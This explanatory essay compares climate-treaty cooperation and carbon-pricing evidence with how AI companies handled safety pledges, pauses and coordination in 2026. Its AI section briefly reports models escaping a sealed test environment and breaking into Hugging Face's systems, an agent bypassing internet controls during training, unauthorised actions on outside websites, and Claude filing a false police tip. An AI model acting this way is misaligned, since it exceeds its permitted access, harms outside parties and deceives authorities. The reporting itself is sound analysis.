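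The treaty has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China using air measurements from South Korea and Japan. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell back.

CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Velders and colleagues (2007) calculated in *The Importance of the Montreal Protocol in Protecting Climate* that removing them had already done far more to limit warming than the first targets of the Kyoto Protocol would if every country met them. Some of the replacements trap heat too, so the Montreal Protocol's members agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

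### Kyoto's binding targets

The Kyoto Protocol set legally binding emission limits for rich countries but not for poorer ones. As a group, the rich countries had to bring their average emissions for 2008 to 2012 about 5% below the 1990 level. According to *Climate Change Governance* (2021), Germany accepted a cut of 21%, while some middle-income countries could increase their emissions. A country that found its target too expensive could pay for projects in poorer countries and count the resulting emission cuts toward its own target.

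The Kyoto Protocol had no penalty comparable to the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, and it could take effect only after countries responsible for 55% of the emissions counted towards this threshold had ratified it. Once the United States refused to ratify, the others needed Russia, which hesitated for years. *Climate Change Governance* explains that by the time Russia joined, its emissions were far below its limit, so it had a large surplus of permits to sell. This surplus, which negotiators called "hot air", came from the collapse of Soviet industry after 1990, not from climate policy.

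Because of hot air, compliance is a misleading measure of what the Kyoto Protocol achieved. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen 2016) used the final accounts to show that all 36 countries that took part to the end met their obligations, nine of them with the help of bought credits. As a group they beat their target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, largely because of the former communist countries and partly because of the 2008 recession.

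Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, estimated the treaty's own effect by comparing countries that had binding targets with countries that did not. Governments that were already cutting emissions may have been more willing to accept targets, which would make the treaty look more effective than it was. The researchers therefore predicted each country's participation from its membership of the International Criminal Court. They assumed that membership reflected a general willingness to join treaties, and that this willingness affected emissions only through participation in Kyoto.

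"Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations" (2012) estimated that Kyoto targets reduced emissions within a country's borders by about 7%. But the country's carbon footprint, which includes emissions from making the goods it imports, did not fall, and imports made up a larger share of it. The paper used membership of the International Criminal Court to help predict which countries took on targets, and assumed that membership did not affect emissions in any other way. Nobody can test that assumption directly. If it is right, a large part of Kyoto's apparent success came from moving emissions to other countries.

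Two other studies used synthetic controls. This method compares each country that had a target with a weighted average of countries that had none, with the weights chosen so that the average matched the country's emissions before the treaty. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, found that emissions in countries with targets were about 7% lower than in the comparison group. Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, examined the major emitters one by one and found very little evidence of any reduction. Few rich countries lacked a target, so there were few good comparisons, and an effect between zero and 7% is about as much as the evidence supports.

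The credits from poorer countries probably weakened the treaty further. Calel, Colmer and colleagues found in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* that at least 52% of the credits for Indian wind farms went to farms that were more profitable than some that investors had built without credits. Investors would very probably have built these farms anyway, so each of their credits let a rich country emit another tonne without saving one in India.

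### Paris and the gap between pledges and targets

The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires every country to submit a new climate plan every five years but lets each decide what its plan contains. Each plan is supposed to go further than the last. Governments report on their progress, but they face no penalty for missing a target. The agreement's goal is to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

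This design solved Kyoto's participation problem, since almost every country joined, but it left researchers without a group of similar countries that stayed out. They can still compare projections from before and after 2015. In 2015 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and other forecasters expected existing policies to lead to more than 3°C of warming by 2100, and UNEP now expects 2.8°C. According to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025), UNEP says the agreement played a key role in lowering such projections. That is plausible, but cheaper solar power and changes in method also lowered them. The *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributed 0.1°C of that year's 0.3°C improvement to changes in method.

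UNEP published its newest estimates in October 2026. These figures come from the summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). All cuts are relative to 2025, when the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

| Path | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 | Likely warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| New national pledges, fully carried out | 5–8% | 11–15% | 2.6°C by 2100 |
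| Path that stays below 2°C | 11% | 24% | Peak of 1.9°C |
| Lowest path that returns to 1.5°C | 18% | 45% | Peak of 1.7–1.8°C, then about 1.5°C by 2100 |

The 2.6°C figure appears in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) and assumes that countries continue similar efforts after their pledges end. The last path also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and UNEP is unsure whether that is possible.

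Even if countries keep all their promises, including those that depend on foreign help, emissions in 2035 will be 16 billion tonnes above the 1.5°C path and 6 billion tonnes above the 2°C path. The 1.5°C gap would have been 25 billion tonnes by the previous year's standard. It is smaller now because UNEP replaced a path that countries could no longer follow with one that allows more warming.

The gap between what countries have pledged and what their policies will deliver also narrowed. Mail & Guardian reports that this was largely because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge after the United States left the agreement, and that other governments had made little progress in aligning their policies with their pledges.

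The United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, and its exit from the underlying UN convention is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). No other country had followed by mid-November, as the Brazilian diplomat who led the 2025 climate conference pointed out in Folha de Pernambuco's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026).

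Changes in American policy have mattered more for emissions than the formal exit. UNEP projects that American emissions in 2030 will be almost 0.9 billion tonnes higher than they would have been under the previous administration's policies, according to Common Dreams' *UN Report Shows How Killing Progress on Climate Pollution* (2026). The estimate comes from models of the two sets of policies, and courts may still overturn some of the changes. It also shows that the agreement can do little when a government reverses its policies.

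The latest annual climate conference, COP31, ended in Antalya on 22 November 2026 without an overall agreement. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) describes almost 50 hours of extra negotiation, mainly over whether the text should repeat a 2023 commitment to move away from fossil fuels. The final draft did not mention fossil fuels, and the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected. These decisions need consensus, so a few governments can block a text they consider too strong or too weak.

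Countries at COP31 failed to agree on a final pact but settled 36 narrower items, including rules for talks on climate finance, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Sources close to the Turkish presidency told the paper that Saudi Arabia had eventually accepted a reference to fossil fuels, and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade. Publicly, the EU said the text lacked a clear commitment on fossil fuels and put too much emphasis on capturing carbon, as Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal* reports. The Paris Agreement does not depend on these annual texts, so the national plans remain in force.

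### Do carbon prices reduce emissions?

Carbon prices are easier to evaluate than treaties, because some factories and regions pay them while similar ones do not. Suppose that emissions fell from 100 to 80 at plants with a carbon price, and from 100 to 88 at comparable plants without one. The falls were 20 and 12, so the price seems to have caused the difference of 8. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that, without the price, emissions would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

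Comparing the two groups can also make relocated emissions look like a reduction. If the carbon price only moved some production from the first group to the second, both might have ended at 84 without it. Total emissions would then be 168 with or without the price, so its effect on the total would be zero.

Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, combined 80 studies that estimated what emissions would have been without a carbon price. The studies contained 483 estimates and covered 21 carbon taxes and permit markets. Emissions fell under at least 17 of them, even though most of the prices were low. The reductions ranged from 5% to 21%, or from 4% to 15% after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish large, clear effects more often than small or uncertain ones.

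*Does Carbon Pricing Reduce Emissions?* (Green 2021), an earlier review of 37 studies, seems more pessimistic. It found that most carbon prices had reduced emissions by between 0% and 2% a year. The EU's permit market achieved 0% to 1.5% a year, and carbon taxes generally did better than permit markets. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because Green reports annual rather than total cuts. An additional cut of 1% a year for ten years adds up to 9.6%, well within the range that Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found. The reviews differ more in the standard they use to judge the cuts. Green compares them with the cuts needed to limit climate change, and by that standard they are small.

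Power stations and factories in the EU carbon market emitted about half as much in 2024 as in 2005, but renewable-energy subsidies, the 2008 recession and the closure of old coal plants also contributed to the fall. To isolate the market's effect, Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union Emissions Trading System Reduced CO2 Emissions Despite Low Prices*, used sectors outside the market to predict what the sectors inside it would have emitted without it. They estimated that the market cut emissions by just over a billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of the EU's total emissions in those years.

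*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, by Colmer and colleagues, compared French manufacturers in the carbon market with similar ones outside it. The regulated firms cut emissions by 14% to 16%, and the researchers found no sign that these firms had shrunk or moved dirty production elsewhere. However, firms received many permits free at the time, which gave them little reason to leave.

Sweden's carbon tax reduced emissions from transport. Andersson (2019), in *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions*, combined other rich countries into a "synthetic Sweden" whose transport emissions matched the real country's before 1990. After Sweden introduced the carbon tax and a sales tax on fuel, its transport emissions were about 11% lower than the synthetic ones in an average year. The carbon tax alone lowered emissions by about 6%.

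Little of this evidence shows what a high carbon price would do. *Carbon pricing works*, published by the research institute PIK, notes that the 2024 review does not cover the large recent price increases. Dozens of schemes have not been evaluated at all. Existing schemes cover a little over a quarter of the world's emissions, so if each cut the emissions it covers by 10%, the world total would fall by less than 3%.

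Voters can also remove a carbon price. Australia introduced one in 2012 and repealed it in 2014 after a change of government. Canada stopped charging consumers for carbon in 2025, although most households had been receiving more in rebates than they paid. Studies of schemes that survived may therefore overstate what a government can expect when it introduces a carbon price.

### Prices compared with other policies

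In *Climate Policies That Achieved Major Emission Reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) used a computer program to search for sudden, large falls in emissions, sector by sector, in 41 countries between 1998 and 2022. To estimate what emissions would otherwise have been, they used the same sector in other countries, adjusting for factors such as income and weather. They then checked which of 1,500 policies governments had introduced at about the time of each fall. Studies usually work in the opposite direction, choosing a policy and then measuring its effect.

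"Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions: Global evidence from two decades" found 63 large falls in emissions that coincided with a policy change. These falls totalled between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, equal to 1% to 3% of the greenhouse gases the world emitted in 2025. Most followed a combination of policies. Subsidies and bans rarely coincided with a large fall unless they were combined with a tax or another price on emissions, but taxes sometimes did on their own.

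The other policies may still have reduced emissions. A subsidy that lowers emissions by 1% a year for 20 years produces no sudden fall, so the program would not detect it. When a government introduces four policies in two years, the method also cannot show which one worked. The study is better evidence that large, rapid cuts are possible than that any particular policy is useless. UNEP's 2026 report reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had reduced emissions, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026).

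### Europe's charge on imported carbon

A country with a high carbon price risks losing factories to countries without one. The EU long prevented this by giving its heavy industries free permits, but these weakened the pressure to cut emissions. It is now replacing the free permits with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Importers had to start reporting emissions in October 2023, and the charge applies to goods imported since 1 January 2026. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity.

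Suppose that making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide and that EU permits cost €80. At the full rate, an importer would owe €160. If the steelmaker had paid €30 for each tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the importer could deduct €60 and would owe €100. The EU is phasing the charge in as it withdraws the free permits, from 2.5% in 2026 to 48.5% in 2030 and 100% in 2034. For steel with average emissions from a country with no carbon price, the importer would owe about €4 for 2026 and €78 for 2030. Under the rules the EU adopted in 2025, importers begin buying the certificates for their 2026 imports in February 2027.

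The deduction gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon even if they don't care about the climate. A government that charges its own steelmakers for carbon keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe. This resembles Nordhaus's climate club, but the incentive is much weaker because the charge falls only on the carbon in a few products, not on all of an outsider's exports. A country that sells 5% of its steel to Europe might have to tax all of its steel to avoid the charge on that 5%. It could more easily send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere.

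Several governments have nevertheless moved towards carbon prices since the EU announced the plan. Brazil passed a law to create a permit market in 2024, Türkiye did the same in 2025, and China extended its market to steel, cement and aluminium. Türkiye's law is the strongest evidence that the EU plan influenced these decisions, because Türkiye sells a large share of its exports to the EU. China's extension is weaker evidence, because China had planned to add these industries for years. A convincing test would compare countries that depend heavily on the European market with similar countries that do not, but it is too early for the results to mean much.

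The charge has also provoked the resistance that Barrett and Dannenberg feared. Russia challenged it at the World Trade Organization in 2025, and India has repeatedly called it protectionism. At the 2025 climate conference, countries agreed for the first time to discuss how trade policy helps or hinders climate action, according to WRI, an environmental research organisation. SDG News (2025) reports that the talks will last three years and include border charges. No major trading partner has retaliated with a tariff so far, but hardly anyone has paid much under the charge.

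### Cheaper solar power and batteries

A cheaper substitute for coal can remove the dilemma. In the ten-country example, a cut costs the country making it 0.10 and returns 0.05 to that country. If new technology lowered the cost to 0.04, every country would gain from its own cut and would make it without a treaty, a penalty or trust in the others.

Something similar has happened with electricity. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the cost of power from a new large solar plant fell from about 42 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to 4.3 cents in 2024, adjusted for inflation. BloombergNEF, a research company, found that the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack fell by more than 90% over a similar period, to $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025. Scripps News reports that solar capacity has grown seven times faster since the Paris Agreement than forecasters expected.

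Engineers often describe such declines with a learning curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If the rate is 20%, ten doublings reduce the cost to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of the original. The curve fits the history of solar panels well, but the fit doesn't establish that production caused the fall, because cheaper panels also sell better, which increases production.

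Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) tried to separate the causes in *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules*. They wrote the cost of a panel as an equation with variables such as its efficiency, the price and amount of silicon, and the size of the factory, then calculated how much each had contributed to the fall in cost since 1980. Next they judged whether research, larger factories or experience lay behind each improvement. They attributed about 60% of the decline to policies that had enlarged the market, such as subsidies in Japan and Germany. That attribution relies on judgement, and nobody can observe what would have happened without those policies.

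Solar subsidies in one country also benefited others. Gerarden (2023), in *Demanding Innovation*, modelled how panel makers decide to invest in better technology, and found that a subsidy in one country led them to invest more, which later increased solar use elsewhere. German politicians funded solar partly because they opposed nuclear power and hoped to create a new industry. China, which now makes more than 80% of the world's panels, wanted exports and energy security. Motives that the treaty models leave out therefore contributed a good deal to the fall in solar prices.

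Cheap clean technology solves only part of the problem. A company choosing what to build compares the full cost of a solar plant with that of a new coal plant. But an existing coal plant is already paid for, and its owner will keep running it as long as the electricity sells for more than the cost of fuel and upkeep. Solar power can therefore meet most new demand without closing many old plants. Steel, cement and aviation also still lack a clean alternative at a comparable price.

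Governments can also slow the spread of a technology that would otherwise outcompete its rivals. Scripps News reports that the US administration has ended tax credits for solar and wind projects and ordered coal plants to stay open longer than their owners had planned. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) reports that UNEP attributes the increase to growing demand for electricity and a rebound in coal power.

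## How AI companies and governments behave under competition

Governments have been making and breaking climate promises for more than thirty years. AI companies only began publishing formal promises about dangerous models in 2023, so there is much less behavior to examine. Most of the useful evidence comes from 2026, when one leading company withdrew a promise to pause, its main rival paused twice, and both asked for limits on the whole industry.

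Executives often describe their own position much as the race models do, but what their companies do fits those models only in part.

### A promise to pause, and its withdrawal

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping people build biological weapons, and matched them with safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced a stricter set of safeguards at a cost it considered reasonable.

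On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause, partly, it said, because the danger levels had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but passing did not show that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic also complained of an "anti-regulatory political climate" and thought one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. It cited an estimate by the research organisation RAND that nobody can yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

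The company emphasized competition more when speaking to journalists. It blamed "heightened competition" as well as weak regulation in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments while "competitors are blazing ahead".

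The technical difficulties cannot be the whole explanation. A company with no rivals and patient investors could wait until it knew how to build a safeguard, as the old policy prescribed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The mill owner who gave up coal faced the same difficulty. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise because of what it expected rivals to do.

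### Promises that depend on rivals

The new policy still promises delays, but these promises depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
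| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match their safeguards, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Several close competitors, at least one of them careless | No specific promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

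The last row describes the most dangerous kind of race. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise in the second row, and Anthropic itself judges the evidence. A player in a coordination game behaves this way when it doubts that the others will cooperate.

OpenAI had added a similar condition ten months earlier. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that the company might change its requirements if another laboratory released a high-risk system without comparable protection. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than its rival's. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind called the safety of frontier AI a global public good and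 warned that it might adopt some measures only if others did. Even Anthropic's old policy, in a footnote to the October 2024 version, allowed weaker safeguards if a reckless rival had already created so much risk that Anthropic would add little to it.

These clauses are good evidence that the companies see safety as a collective-action problem, but weaker evidence that competition has lowered any particular safeguard, because a company can reserve a right and never use it.

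Critics thought Anthropic's change did harm beyond the company. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trusted any laboratory's promises. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from both safety researchers and people who favour faster AI development.

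The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He admitted to many mistakes but wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He also wrote that being at the front gives a company more influence over the others' safety practices, but he conceded the critics' central point that it speeds up the whole field.

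### Pauses by one company

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is the best evidence against a simple race to the bottom. In July some of its models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

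OpenAI announced its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company reported that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

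Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that four days earlier, Anthropic had published a 186-page risk report and said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI's two-week pause had begun before that statement, so it was not a response to Anthropic. But OpenAI still kept its largest run on hold after its closest competitor had said it didn't need to pause.

The next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the controls meant to keep it off the internet and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run for good, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the pause ended on 1 October.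 OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access.

No law or treaty required any of this, but OpenAI had good reasons of its own to stop. A model that breaks into other companies' computers exposes its maker to lawsuits and embarrassment, so the company bears much of the harm it causes. In such a case, the theory of free riding predicts some restraint, but too little. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the company's framework had already committed it to pausing development at the Critical level.

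The pauses were also short, lasting about 25 days in total, and affected only part of the company's work. In Gan's race model, a company loses 2.75% of the value at stake if it delays by a month, so even a complete stop of that length would have lost it a little over 2%. Nobody has yet seen whether a leading company would stop for a year while its rivals continued.

### From separate pauses to a common limit

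Many people inside the industry want a way to slow all the companies at once. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July that asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who thought survival depended on coordinating to slow down. The request fits Olson's argument, since people who expect others to free ride have reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone, themselves included.

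On 12 September, Amodei went further and called for slower progress now. Under the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic would immediately, on its own, give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Common limits on speed would have to wait for coordination among companies and then among countries. Some of the coordination among companies would be legally difficult without government support.

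OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit such evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details needed work. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* points out that a coordinated slowdown has little precedent in such a competitive industry. It was unclear whether competition authorities would let companies slow down together, or how investors would react.

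In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the state legislators who wrote three AI safety laws urged the laboratories to set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing immediately. The accord that the companies reached with the federal government on 29 September is voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that six executives signed it, promising internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. None of these measures limits how fast a company may advance. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the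 meeting but did not sign.

OpenAI made the most specific offer. On 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each actual next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has lower perplexity, so an agreement would set a minimum.

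Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered within a week in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that relying on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. That kind of training, which OpenAI had paused in August, can make a model better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text.

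In the exchange, two fierce competitors negotiated in public about a shared limit, though neither had yet accepted one. The most pessimistic race models don't allow for such negotiation.

### Three predictions borrowed from climate politics

Aklin and Mildenberger tested the free-riding account of climate politics with three strong predictions. The same predictions can be put to AI companies.

| If free riding explains conduct | Evidence for | Evidence against |
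|---|---|---|
| Nobody accepts costly restraint until an institution binds everyone | Anthropic withdrew its promise, citing rivals and weak regulation | OpenAI paused twice; Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in 2025 |
| Companies do more when others do more | Similar frameworks followed Anthropic's in 2023; OpenAI matched its offer on evaluators | OpenAI kept its largest run on hold after Anthropic had said it need not pause |
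| When one company retreats, others follow | Anthropic weakened its promise after OpenAI had made its own conditional | OpenAI tightened its controls six months after Anthropic's retreat |

The strong form of the first prediction is wrong here, as it was for Finland's carbon tax. Companies do restrain themselves without a higher authority, at least when they give up only a modest amount by doing so and face much of the danger themselves.

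The second holds up better for AI than for climate policy, though imitation has other explanations, including competition for staff. Amodei says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon become interested in the practice. If he is right, this competition spreads safety measures without anyone fearing a free rider. However, he is describing the success of his own strategy and gives no figures.

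Companies may also act alike because the same thing has happened to them. In October, OpenAI resumed frontier training without internet access, and Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations, as it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Each had just discovered its own models taking unauthorised actions on outside websites. This makes it hard to tell why the companies acted alike, a difficulty that Melnick's study of climate laws also faced.

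The order of events is weak evidence for or against the third prediction. Anthropic's February 2026 announcement does not mention OpenAI's clause from the previous year, and a company that wanted to follow Anthropic's retreat would probably not have paused that summer.

Most of this evidence concerns two companies that reacted to each other, so the table has far fewer independent cases than entries. They are also the companies that talk most about safety. A study of how competition affects the industry would need to look just as closely at Meta, xAI and the Chinese laboratories.

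Companies' statements about their motives are even weaker evidence. Any firm that wants to go faster can use its rivals as a convenient excuse, and a firm that may soon sell shares gets good publicity from saying it stopped for safety. The most telling decisions may never become public, because a laboratory that shortens a safety test does not announce it. Even incidents can take months to emerge. Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July 2026, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

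No one can observe how fast OpenAI or Anthropic would have moved without the other. As Kennard and Schnakenberg showed for climate policy, self-interested players may do more, less or the same when a rival pulls back. The record rules out the crudest picture of a race, but it doesn't show how much slower and safer development would be without one.

### Investors, employees and voters

Distributive conflict, the struggle over who gains and who loses, is the main alternative to free riding as an explanation of climate politics. In the AI industry, this conflict occurs within companies as well as within countries.

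Investors push AI companies to move fast. According to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than that amount to future spending by late October 2026, mostly on data centres and their equipment and energy. Some of the leases run for 30 years. A company with such obligations would need revenue from new models even if it had no competitors. But it may have signed the leases only because its competitors were building too, so these commitments do not cleanly separate investor pressure from competition as explanations for the speed.

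Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public adds to the pressure. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but noted that Amodei's company was winning the race and advertising a potential $30 trillion market. He objected to letting the industry regulate itself. By contrast, in remarks reprinted in Zee News' *It can take over the internet*, Altman said it would be ill-advised for his own company to go public in 2026 "given everything happening with safety".

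Employees often press companies to be more cautious. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had left by August, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety group Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have followed if there had been no pause. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing the companies of "gambling with our lives", three days before Amodei published his call to slow down. The timing alone does not show that the resignation influenced Amodei. People who can train frontier models are scarce, and a company that loses them falls behind, so competition can reward caution in this respect.

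AI companies also fight over regulation. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz are among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that began in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes strict state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in 2026, yet its proposals disappointed many safety advocates. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) describes a draft that the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws. A company that only wanted a rule to bind its rivals would have little reason to prefer a weak one, so the draft is some evidence that developers want to protect their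 own interests from regulators.

Most voters would accept slower progress. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults said it was, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump nevertheless rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". As in the coal-mine example, a small group with a great deal at stake may be prevailing over millions. But the poll doesn't measure how much those millions care, and people who say AI is moving too fast may still vote on other issues, such as the price of petrol.

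### Are the United States and China racing?

Trump's remark describes a race between states, and American policy partly fits that description. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Chinese laboratories had been renting access abroad to chips they could not import. If the Chinese company Moonshot loses that access altogether, it expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

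Several scholars doubt that "race" is the right word. Paul Scharre, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), pointed out that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race in the usual sense, although he feared that rivals would cut corners on testing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that China was pushing hard to reach superintelligence first. He thought China's leaders were more interested in using AI throughout the economy, and that talk of a race could help cause one.

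Two countries are in a race if they want the same thing and each speeds up because of the other. The United States says it is in a race, but China's position is less clear. The state-run Global Times, quoted by Alberto, attacked Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Yet in November the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards.

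These statements are no more reliable a guide to conduct than a company's press release, but they do show that an American laboratory cannot simply assume China is indifferent to the danger. The two governments also took a small step together during a state visit in September by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, for which Amodei credits the White House.

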